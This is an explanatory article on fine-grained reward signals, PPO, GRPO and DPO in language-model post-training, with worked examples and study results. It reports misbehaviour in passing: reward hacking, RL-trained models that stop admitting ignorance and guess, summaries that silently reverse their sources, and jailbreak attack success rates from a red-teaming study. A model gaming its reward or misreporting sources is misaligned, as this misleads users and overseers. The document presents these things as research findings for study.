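# Fine-grained reward signals for aligning language models after supervised fine-tuning

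## Supervised fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning

A fine-grained reward signal is feedback for training language models that shows where an answer is wrong or which quality it lacks, not just how good it is overall. Developers use such signals after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually one number for the whole answer. Researchers study how much a more detailed score improves the model and what new problems it causes.

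All of this rests on a small amount of machinery, which is easiest to follow with a single prompt.

### From pretrained model to example answers

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. In reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, this rule for choosing the next token is called a policy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action as the next token, and an episode as one complete answer.

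Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, which is different from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

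Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in turning a model that continues text into one that answers prompts. The task is still next-token prediction, but the data now consist only of prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token of the example answer given the prompt and the tokens before it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with answers from contractors, to fine-tune InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT largely followed. Later projects use far more examples. Lambert puts the SFT set for Tülu 3 at about a million, most of them written by other models.

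### A model that scores answers

The SFT model responds to prompts in the right form, but the content is sometimes wrong. Because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the same prompt yields different answers. Some are better than others, and the next step is to measure how much better.

For some prompts, a program called a verifier can score an answer by comparing the final result with a known solution or by running code against tests. Most requests have no known solution, and people cannot read every answer that a training run produces. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score in place of a human rater. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

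The training data for a reward model are comparisons. A labeler sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. To turn picks into scores, the standard approach assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

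The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, it predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. The loss is then 0.31 if the labeler preferred A and 1.31 if the labeler preferred B. In the second case, training pushes the scores harder, raising B's and lowering A's. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. Because the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

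To collect comparisons faster, the same team had labelers rank four to nine answers at a time across 33,000 prompts, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The labels were noisy, with any two labelers agreeing on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on one set of labelers' comparisons predicted a held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, close to the rate at which labelers agreed with each other.

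### Reward minus distance

With a score in hand, the last step changes the policy so that it earns more of it. The usual objective, for a prompt x and an answer y that the policy π writes, is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers that the policy generates. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀, normally the SFT model. For a single answer, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly the divergence is penalized.

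Without the second term, the policy would learn to produce whatever answers the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. They also restate the known result that the best possible policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers begin equally probable and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-reward answer ends up 2.7 times as probable as the other when β = 1 and about 22,000 times as probable when β = 0.1. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

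Direct preference optimization (DPO) inverts this result to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues put that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparisons train the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

### PPO

The other route is RL, in which the policy writes fresh answers throughout training. Two algorithms dominate current practice, according to Yang and colleagues. The older is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Alongside the policy, PPO trains a value model that predicts the remaining reward from a partly written answer. A token's advantage measures how much better or worse the outcome after that token was than the value model predicted.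 The update makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and those with negative advantage less probable. Because PPO takes several update steps on the same batch of answers, it could change the policy too much, so it uses clipping to limit the change. The algorithm tracks the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once that ratio has moved more than a set fraction ε, typically 0.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with ε = 0.2 reached an average normalised score of 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Without clipping or any other penalty, the score was −0.39.

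### GRPO

The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so training it takes substantial memory and compute. It also has to learn to predict, at every token, a score that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives both reasons for dropping the value model. It introduces Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which instead takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. One round of GRPO works as follows.

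1. The policy writes a group of G answers to one prompt.
2. A reward model or verifier gives each answer a score R.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each R and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage A, and every token in the answer receives it.
4. The policy moves to increase the quantity below, where ρ is the same probability ratio as in PPO.

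average over answers of { average over the answer's tokens of [ min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ) − β·KL ] }

The objective includes the KL term directly. Developers using PPO usually subtract it from the reward at each token instead, which would complicate calculating the advantages here.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the earlier question of who was president in 2006, and a verifier scores each answer 1 if it names George W. Bush and 0 otherwise.

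| Answer | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush was president in 2006. | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| George W. Bush, a former governor of Florida, was president in 2006. | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Bill Clinton was president in 2006. | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Al Gore, a former vice-president, was president in 2006. | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The mean score is 0.5 and each score lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token of the first two answers more probable and every token of the last two less probable. If three answers had been right, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, giving each right answer an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare wrong answer has a larger effect than a common right one.

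If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same score with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. Hard prompts are affected most. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tried to train models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only answers that contained it. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task, while another that started at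 about 0.5% never learned it.

*DeepSeekMath* reports sampling 64 answers per question and using a β of 0.04. GRPO raised the SFT model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

Later work has revised parts of the formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces two biases to its divisions. Averaging over an answer's tokens gives short correct answers a larger push per token than long correct ones, and long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a question's weight depend on its difficulty. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions and, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the KL term as well. Another variant, DAPO, keeps the division by the standard deviation but discards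 groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to solve mathematics problems with tools, follows DAPO in omitting the KL penalty, on the grounds that this helps exploration. The objective given earlier is the textbook form, and recent training runs may well omit its KL penalty.

### One score for the whole answer

None of these variants changes what the score refers to. It is a holistic reward, one number for the whole answer. The formal description places it at the last token and gives every earlier token a reward of zero. (The KL penalty does vary from token to token, but it measures distance from the starting model and has nothing to do with whether a token is right.)

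The second answer in the table shows the problem. The false remark about Florida received the same +1 as the correct name, although Bush had been governor of Texas. Tokens correctly describing Al Gore as a former vice-president received −1. GRPO does not distinguish between such tokens. PPO's value model could in principle, since it makes a separate prediction at each token, but it has to learn the distinction from the same final scores.

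Averaging over many groups partly solves this problem. If remarks about Florida appear as often in wrong answers as in right ones, their gains and losses roughly cancel, while the president's name keeps gaining. A single score can therefore train a model, as the *DeepSeekMath* results confirm, but it takes many samples to separate the tokens that mattered from those that happened to be nearby, especially in long answers, which contain more irrelevant tokens. Averaging can't correct for a quality that the score doesn't measure. The verifier checked only for the president's name, so training would not discourage the remarks about Florida, however many samples it used.

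People can give more detailed feedback than a ranking. For its evaluations, the InstructGPT team had labelers mark separately whether an answer made up facts, broke a constraint in the instruction or gave harmful advice. But the reward model's loss used only the rankings. When an answer of several paragraphs scored low, the score did not indicate which sentence was at fault, or whether the problem was a false claim or a missed instruction.

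## What reinforcement learning adds after supervised fine-tuning

A reward can make a model more trustworthy than imitation can, according to one argument for keeping the reward stage. The alternative is to skip that stage and collect better example answers, which may seem reasonable if one score for a whole answer is a very coarse signal. The argument for keeping it has three premises.

1. Example answers contain facts that the model does not know, and imitating them teaches it to guess.
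2. SFT never penalises the model's own mistakes. RL scores the answers that the model currently gives and makes the bad ones less likely.
3. Training on its own answers changes a model less than training on someone else's, so it does less damage to what the model already knew.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that an honest answer receives a higher reward than a confident guess. This premise is usually left out of the argument, and most of the counter-evidence concerns it.

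### Does imitation teach guessing?

If an example answer places Benedict in Hubbard County and the base model has no idea where Benedict is, SFT still raises the probability of "Hubbard County". The model may learn the fact, but several researchers, including Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, conjectured that it instead learns to answer questions about places with a confident place name.

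Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each factual question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and called the fact unknown if the model never answered correctly, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and measured its accuracy on separate questions that it had to answer from what it learned in pretraining.

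The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples had done almost no harm because the model had barely learned them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. In a linear fit, a training set made up entirely of learned known facts adds 7.3 points to test accuracy, and one made up entirely of learned unknown facts subtracts 8.3. When the set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the base model had known best fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training.

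The same team tried a remedy that needs no RL, replacing the training answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". After long training on a set in which half the questions were unknown, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 38.8% right. The relabelled model answered 55.6% of them and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 34 right and 21 wrong, compared with 39 right and 61 wrong for the ordinary model. Imitation can teach a model to abstain if the examples include abstention, but the model then gives fewer correct answers.

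All of this came from one model and short answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the damage on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, with a drop of about 15 points on facts the model had known, but they explain it differently. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, using realistic names such as "Bergadena" for some places and random identifiers for others. The model knew neither set, so if SFT were simply teaching it to guess, both should have done similar harm. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by between 0 and 4 for the random identifiers. The likelier cause is interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece.

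Their best fix modifies SFT itself. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then added a penalty for moving away from that copy's output probabilities. Performance on known facts then dropped by about 2 points instead of 15, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

These results weaken the guessing premise but don't refute it. Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions that the model used to get right, whereas the worry about guessing mostly concerns questions it could never answer. On those, Gekhman and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that a fine-tuned model's responses mimic the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training examples. If those responses sounded confident, its answers will probably sound confident too.

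### Penalising the model's own mistakes

SFT and RL have similar-looking losses. For an answer y to a prompt x, they are:

SFT: −log π(y | x), where y comes from a person or another model

RL: −A · log π(y | x), where y comes from the policy and the advantage A can be negative

A model might give "Bill Clinton" a 30% probability when asked who was president in 2006. SFT on the answer "George W. Bush" lowers that probability only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one, so it also lowers the probability of correct alternatives such as "the younger Bush". RL will sample the Clinton answer about three times in ten, score it as wrong and lower its probability directly.

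This premise follows from the formulas, but RL can only work on answers that the policy writes. In the film-quotation experiment described earlier, Clay and colleagues also used SFT to change the starting point. When they first trained a model to produce the line some of the time, RL with the same pass-or-fail reward succeeded quickly. When they suppressed the line beforehand, RL never found it. They argue that a denser reward, such as one based on how few edits separate an answer from the target, can get round this problem. With a sparse reward, though, RL depends on an earlier stage to make good answers reasonably likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* also found that RL achieved its gains only after SFT had stabilised the model's output format.

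### Does RL disturb less of what the model knew?

A model that forgets facts will make more false statements, so the side effects of training also matter for trustworthiness. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the side effects of SFT and RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, and the RL runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Because the outcome depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach.

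As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models got worse on those benchmarks as they improved on the new task, with the steepest drop in mathematics.

How far a model had moved from its starting point, measured as KL divergence on the new task, predicted how much it forgot. To study this more closely, the team built a toy problem from images of handwritten digits. The model had to name any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. SFT imposed one arbitrary choice among these solutions, while RL let the model settle on one close to what it already did. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fit both methods, with an R² of 0.96. The fit was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

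RL stays close to the starting model because it reweights answers that the model already gives. Negative scores seem to matter less, since on-policy methods, which train on the model's own current answers, made smaller KL shifts whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. SFT can stay close too. In the toy problem, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the correct labels nearest to the starting model, and the model fine-tuned on them forgot less than the one trained with RL. The penalty that Kaplan and colleagues added to SFT works on a similar principle.

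*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on visual navigation and on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, then changed the rules or the appearance of the task. Models trained by RL with a reward for the final outcome generalised to the new versions, while SFT models tended to memorise the training rules. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes much of this difference to data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it. It also cites earlier work in which SFT on a stronger model's answers matched or beat RL on reasoning tasks.

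The evidence for this premise is fairly good, at least for small models and narrow tasks. But none of these comparisons was designed to measure whether a model's answers indicate the limits of its knowledge, which is different from whether it retains that knowledge.

### JT-Safe, stage by stage

Developers who want reinforcement learning to make a model honest have to include honesty in the reward. *JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a China Mobile pipeline that aims to do this for a 35-billion-parameter model.

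1. **Pretraining** supplies the knowledge. After 4.5 trillion tokens of general text, the model reads 1.5 trillion more in which many documents carry labels for date, author, source and safety risk. The idea is that a model can learn to treat a dated news item or an unreliable website accordingly. A final 200 billion tokens extend the length of text that it can handle.
2. **General SFT** teaches the model to follow instructions, using millions of examples across 113 subject areas.
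3. **Safety SFT** uses more than 100,000 examples to teach it to recognise harmful requests, refuse them and offer a safe alternative. A further set of examples covers the reasoning before the answer, since a model can refuse to explain how to make napalm after listing the ingredients in its reasoning.
4. **RL** is meant to reward honesty and an awareness of what the model does not know. It uses GRPO without a KL penalty, on prompts that the SFT model gets right some of the time but not always.

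Three kinds of reward model score the answers in the last stage. The first rates each answer on a five-level safety scale. The second checks correctness by comparing mathematical results, running code or using a language model as a judge. The third, for factual questions, searches the training data for the source of the answer's claims and scores whether evidence supports the claims and whether that evidence is reliable.

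The third reward comes closest to the stated aim, since it should penalise fabrication. But Feng and colleagues describe no reward for saying "I don't know", so although the system discourages unsupported claims, it is unclear whether it encourages the model to abstain.

On ChineseSimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the pretrained model scored 29.7% and the finished model 69.8%. A parallel model without the labelled documents went from 29.1% to 59.3%. Feng and colleagues credit their RL method for the finished model's advantage, but they report no results for a model that stopped after SFT, so the gains could have come from either stage. Much of such a large gain over a base model probably came from learning the question-and-answer format.

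### When refusing earns nothing

A verifier usually scores a correct answer 1 and anything else 0. A guess with a 2% chance of being right therefore scores 0.02 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training favours guessing even when the guess is very unlikely to be right.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Refusal rates fell in all four models, by more than 80% in the worst cases, and ended close to zero.

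The team then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned the reward.

| Model | Refusals of unanswerable problems: standard RL | With 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on GSM8K: standard RL | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 83% | 79% |
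| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 80% | 80% |

After learning to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems, the three larger models also refused factual questions with no answer more often, such as where all aliens live. Their refusal rates on these questions rose from under 10% to between 70% and 99%. The smallest model barely learned to refuse the mathematics problems.

This remedy rewards a refusal only when the problem is unanswerable. If a problem has an answer that the model can't find, refusing earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose the model judges that a problem is unanswerable with probability u, and that it would solve an answerable one with probability p. Refusing earns u on average and attempting an answer earns (1 − u)·p, so refusing has the higher expected reward only when u > (1 − u)·p. The model learns to detect faulty questions, which is useful, but the reward doesn't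 encourage it to admit that it can't answer a sound one.

Two of the four models were base models without instruction SFT, so the experiment does not cleanly test the effect of adding RL after SFT. It does show that RL on a model's own answers can make the model less honest, even when the reward penalises its mistakes.

### Human preferences and silent edits

Human preferences are a richer signal than a verifier's pass or fail. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input, the final InstructGPT model, trained with RL on human preferences, made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had been through neither SFT nor RL, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the RL stage helped.

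Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, can compare training stages because two families of open models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, include intermediate checkpoints. They asked models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which in one document agreed with what models generally believe and in the other contradicted it. A good summary reports the claim in both cases, and may add a separate note of disagreement. The study measures the difference between how often a model reports claims that agree with those beliefs and how often it reports claims that contradict them.

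For Tulu-3 70B, the gap grew from 4.2 percentage points after SFT to 31.2 after DPO. For the 8B model, it grew from 6.3 to 26.1. The final stage, RL with verifiable rewards, did little to close the gap, which ended at 31.4 for the 70B model and 23.2 for the 8B model.

The errors also became harder to spot. On safety-related documents that contradicted the model's beliefs, the share of the 70B model's summaries that stated the opposite of the source, with no indication of the change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

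DPO may not be the only cause. In their own training run, Zahraei and colleagues found a gap of 9.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 12.1. DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the fresh sampling that the case for RL relies on. The problem may lie in the preferences themselves. When the team scored their summaries with the Tulu-3 reward model, it scored the faithful version higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics but only 78.6% on safety topics, where the models departed most from their sources.

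### Reasoning models trained in different ways

A broader comparison seems to favour RL. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their truthfulness questions range from arithmetic to common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also measured how often attempts to draw out harmful content succeeded. Their results for models with 32 billion parameters include these:

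| Model | Training after the base model | Truthfulness (accuracy) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 22.8% | 56.2% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 36.2% | 64.4% |
| DPSK-Qwen-32B | SFT only | 20.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | SFT and RL | 33.5% | 56.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 29.2% | 70.1% |

DAPO-Qwen and DPSK-Qwen share a base model, but only DAPO-Qwen, which was trained by RL, became more truthful. It also became easier to attack. Different organisations trained these models on different data, so the training method is only one of several possible explanations. Qwen3 and GLM-4-Z1 also have different base models. The truthfulness gain did not appear at a smaller size, where two 7B models trained by RL alone scored about a point below their base models. The table is a reason to run a controlled comparison, but on its own it is weak evidence about what RL does.

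### The stage and the reward

In the RL stage, the model trains on samples from its current policy. Training can therefore target the mistakes the model makes, and it tends to keep the model close to where it started. SFT can also gain some of this benefit. When Shenfeld and colleagues used answers from their RL-trained model as SFT examples, the new model matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting.

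Whether a model admits ignorance or reports a source accurately depends much more on what earns the reward than on the algorithm. Shi and colleagues changed a tenth of the training problems and kept the algorithm the same. Zahraei and colleagues ran a similar test on preferences, rebuilding the DPO comparisons to prefer the faithful summary of a disagreeable document. Rerunning only that stage cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. Nobody has yet trained several algorithms on identical preferences to measure the algorithm's contribution.

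Even a well-chosen reward causes problems if it scores the whole answer at once. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, each answer was either a solution or a refusal, but a short biography can mix facts the model knows with guesses. If the model knows nine of ten facts and guesses the tenth, refusing would discard the nine good facts, and a low score for the whole biography would penalize all ten. To teach the model to leave out only the guess, the reward has to score that claim separately.

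## What makes a reward fine-grained

Researchers call a reward fine-grained if it scores a smaller piece of text, such as one claim in a biography rather than the whole biography, if it scores factual accuracy separately from other qualities, or if it has more values than right and wrong. Each of these changes something different about training.

### Density, aspect and reward scale

Density is how often an answer receives a reward, which can be once at the end, after each sentence, after each step of a solution or at every token. An aspect is a quality that has its own score, such as factuality, relevance or safety. The reward scale is the set of values a score can take, anything from two values (pass or fail) to a continuous range.

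A reward's scale, aspects and density can each change while the others stay the same. If one sentence in a ten-sentence biography contains a false date, a developer who gives the whole biography 0 because of the error is using the coarsest possible reward. Giving the biography 0.9, the share of correct sentences, refines only the scale. Giving it 0 for factuality and 1 for relevance adds an aspect. Giving the faulty sentence 0 and each of the others 1 raises the density, and only this change lets the training algorithm treat the faulty sentence differently from the other nine.

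Familiar rewards combine the three properties in different ways:

| Reward | Density | Aspects | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail test of a program | Once per answer | One: correctness | Two values |
| Preference score from a reward model | Once per answer | One: overall quality | Continuous |
| Sentence-level fact check | Once per sentence | One: factuality | Two values per sentence |
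| Rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria | Once per answer | Up to ten | Two values per criterion |

A scorer can also examine an answer in more detail than the policy ever receives. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained models to answer financial questions from retrieved documents. A second language model splits each answer into small facts, each with a company or other entity, a measure, a value and a date, and checks every fact against the documents. The reward for faithfulness is then a single number:

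r = exp( −η · min(number of wrong facts, γ) )

Here η sets how quickly the reward falls and γ caps the number of errors that count. If η were 0.5, an answer would earn 1 with no errors, 0.61 with one and 0.37 with two. The reward has a fine scale but the lowest possible density, with one score per answer. GRPO, the training algorithm, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the signal doesn't identify which fact was wrong.

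The finer scale still helped. On the Qwen3-8B model, it led to more faithful answers than a binary reward that gave 1 only to answers without any error. One likely reason is that when all eight answers in a GRPO group contain a mistake, the binary reward teaches the model nothing, whereas the graded reward still ranks an answer with one mistake above an answer with four. (A coarse scale has its own merits, since small differences between graded scores may be noise.)

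The term "fine-grained" therefore covers quite different experiments, and two papers can both report that fine-grained rewards work without sharing a finding. *TASE* (2025) calls partial credit fine-grained and all-or-nothing scoring coarse-grained, which is a difference in the scoring scale. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies the term to models that score each step or token, including the process reward models common in mathematics. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses it for dividing one score for a whole answer among its parts, which makes the reward denser even though no one has judged the parts.

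### The 2023 framework

The definition by density and aspect comes from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). At the time, RL from human feedback normally gave each answer one preference score. Glaese and colleagues (2022) had already trained separate reward models for different qualities, but they merged the scores into one reward. Wu and colleagues kept the qualities separate and gave each its own density. They argued that people struggle to compare two long answers with different mixtures of faults, and that marking each fault and naming its type is a more concrete task.

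Their method uses PPO with a reward at each token t:

r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = T(k, j)] · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

Each aspect k has its own reward model Rₖ and weight wₖ. The model divides the answer y into segments and scores each segment j. T(k, j) is the position of the segment's last token, and the bracket 1[…] equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere, so the score is added only at the end of the segment. The final term is the usual KL penalty, where aₜ is the token and sₜ is the prompt plus all earlier tokens in the answer. With one reward model and one segment covering the whole answer, the formula reduces to the ordinary holistic reward.

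To illustrate the method, the paper uses the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence claims that it takes longer, which is false. Its second gives as the reason that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. The relevance and factuality models return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error. The completeness model returns a continuous score for the whole answer, which is 1 in this example. With the weights that Wu and colleagues used in their main experiment, and leaving out the KL penalty, the rewards are:

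| Position | Relevance (weight 0.3) | Factuality (weight 0.5) | Completeness (weight 0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of first sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | none | −0.2 |
| End of second sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.1 |

A holistic preference model, in the same illustration, gives −0.35 at the last token and nothing before it.

The fine-grained rewards add up to +0.9 even though the answer is wrong. A correct first sentence would have raised the total to +1.9, and PPO evaluates a token by comparing the outcome with the value model's prediction, so the positive total doesn't mean that training favours the mistake. But it does show how much the total depends on the reward weights.

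PPO also determines how a reward at the end of a sentence affects the words before it. A token's advantage is the sum of the value model's prediction errors from that token onward, each multiplied by λ for every token of distance. The −0.2 affects only the first sentence. The +1.1 can also affect the first sentence, to the extent that the value model did not predict it. Wu and colleagues found that λ = 0.95 worked best with fine-grained rewards and 0.99 with holistic ones. If λ is the only discount, a prediction error 100 tokens later keeps 37% of its weight at 0.99 and less than 1% at 0.95. A single final score has to influence tokens far before it, while frequent rewards let training rely more on nearby signals.

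### Detoxification

The first experiment varied only the density of the reward. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, to write continuations of at most 48 tokens for web text that tends to provoke toxic output. They scored the continuations with Perspective, a widely used classifier that rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic).

The holistic reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. For the dense version, the team queried the classifier after every sentence and rewarded the change:

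reward for sentence j = toxicity(sentences 1 to j−1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to j)

If toxicity is 0.1 after one sentence, 0.6 after two and 0.6 after three, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, so the second sentence gets most of the penalty. The rewards sum to −0.6, while the holistic reward, 1 minus the final toxicity, is 0.4. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so if an empty text scores 0, the two totals always differ by exactly 1. Both rewards therefore rank complete answers identically, and the dense version adds only information about when the toxicity appeared, which isolates the effect of density better than most later comparisons do.

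The team sampled four continuations of each test prompt and recorded the most toxic. They measured fluency by the text's perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to that model.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Holistic reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

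The dense reward also lowered toxicity in fewer training steps, but the two runs used different KL weights. Wu and colleagues tuned each run separately, aiming for similar fluency, and ended with a weight of 0.3 for the holistic reward and 0.1 for the dense one. In their tuning, a heavier KL penalty left toxicity higher, so the difference in weights probably accounts for part of the gap. A lighter penalty would presumably have reduced the holistic run's toxicity, but it would also have further reduced its fluency, which was already worse than the dense run's.

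More seriously, Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity score. The experiment shows that training with sentence-level rewards improves this classifier's score more efficiently, but nobody checked whether human readers would see the same difference. Sentence-level rewards also need a classifier call for every sentence, although that means only two or three calls per 48 tokens.

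### Question answering with three kinds of error

The second experiment varied both density and aspects. Wu and colleagues used T5-large, a Google model, to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 human-written answers, then had crowdworkers mark the errors in its answers to 2,853 further training questions.

The workers looked for text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, for facts that the passages contradicted or did not support, and for missing information. Pairs of workers annotated 300 of the answers independently. They rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) contained a relevance error, and 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The team therefore scored relevance by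 sub-sentence and factuality by sentence. Rewarding each token would have required more precise labels than people could reliably give.

Detailed feedback on one answer took about 6 minutes and cost $1.65 per question. For preference feedback, the same workers compared four answers in all six possible pairs, which took as long and cost as much. Writing a full answer takes about 15 minutes. The 15 workers were chosen after a qualification test and had a human-written answer to consult.

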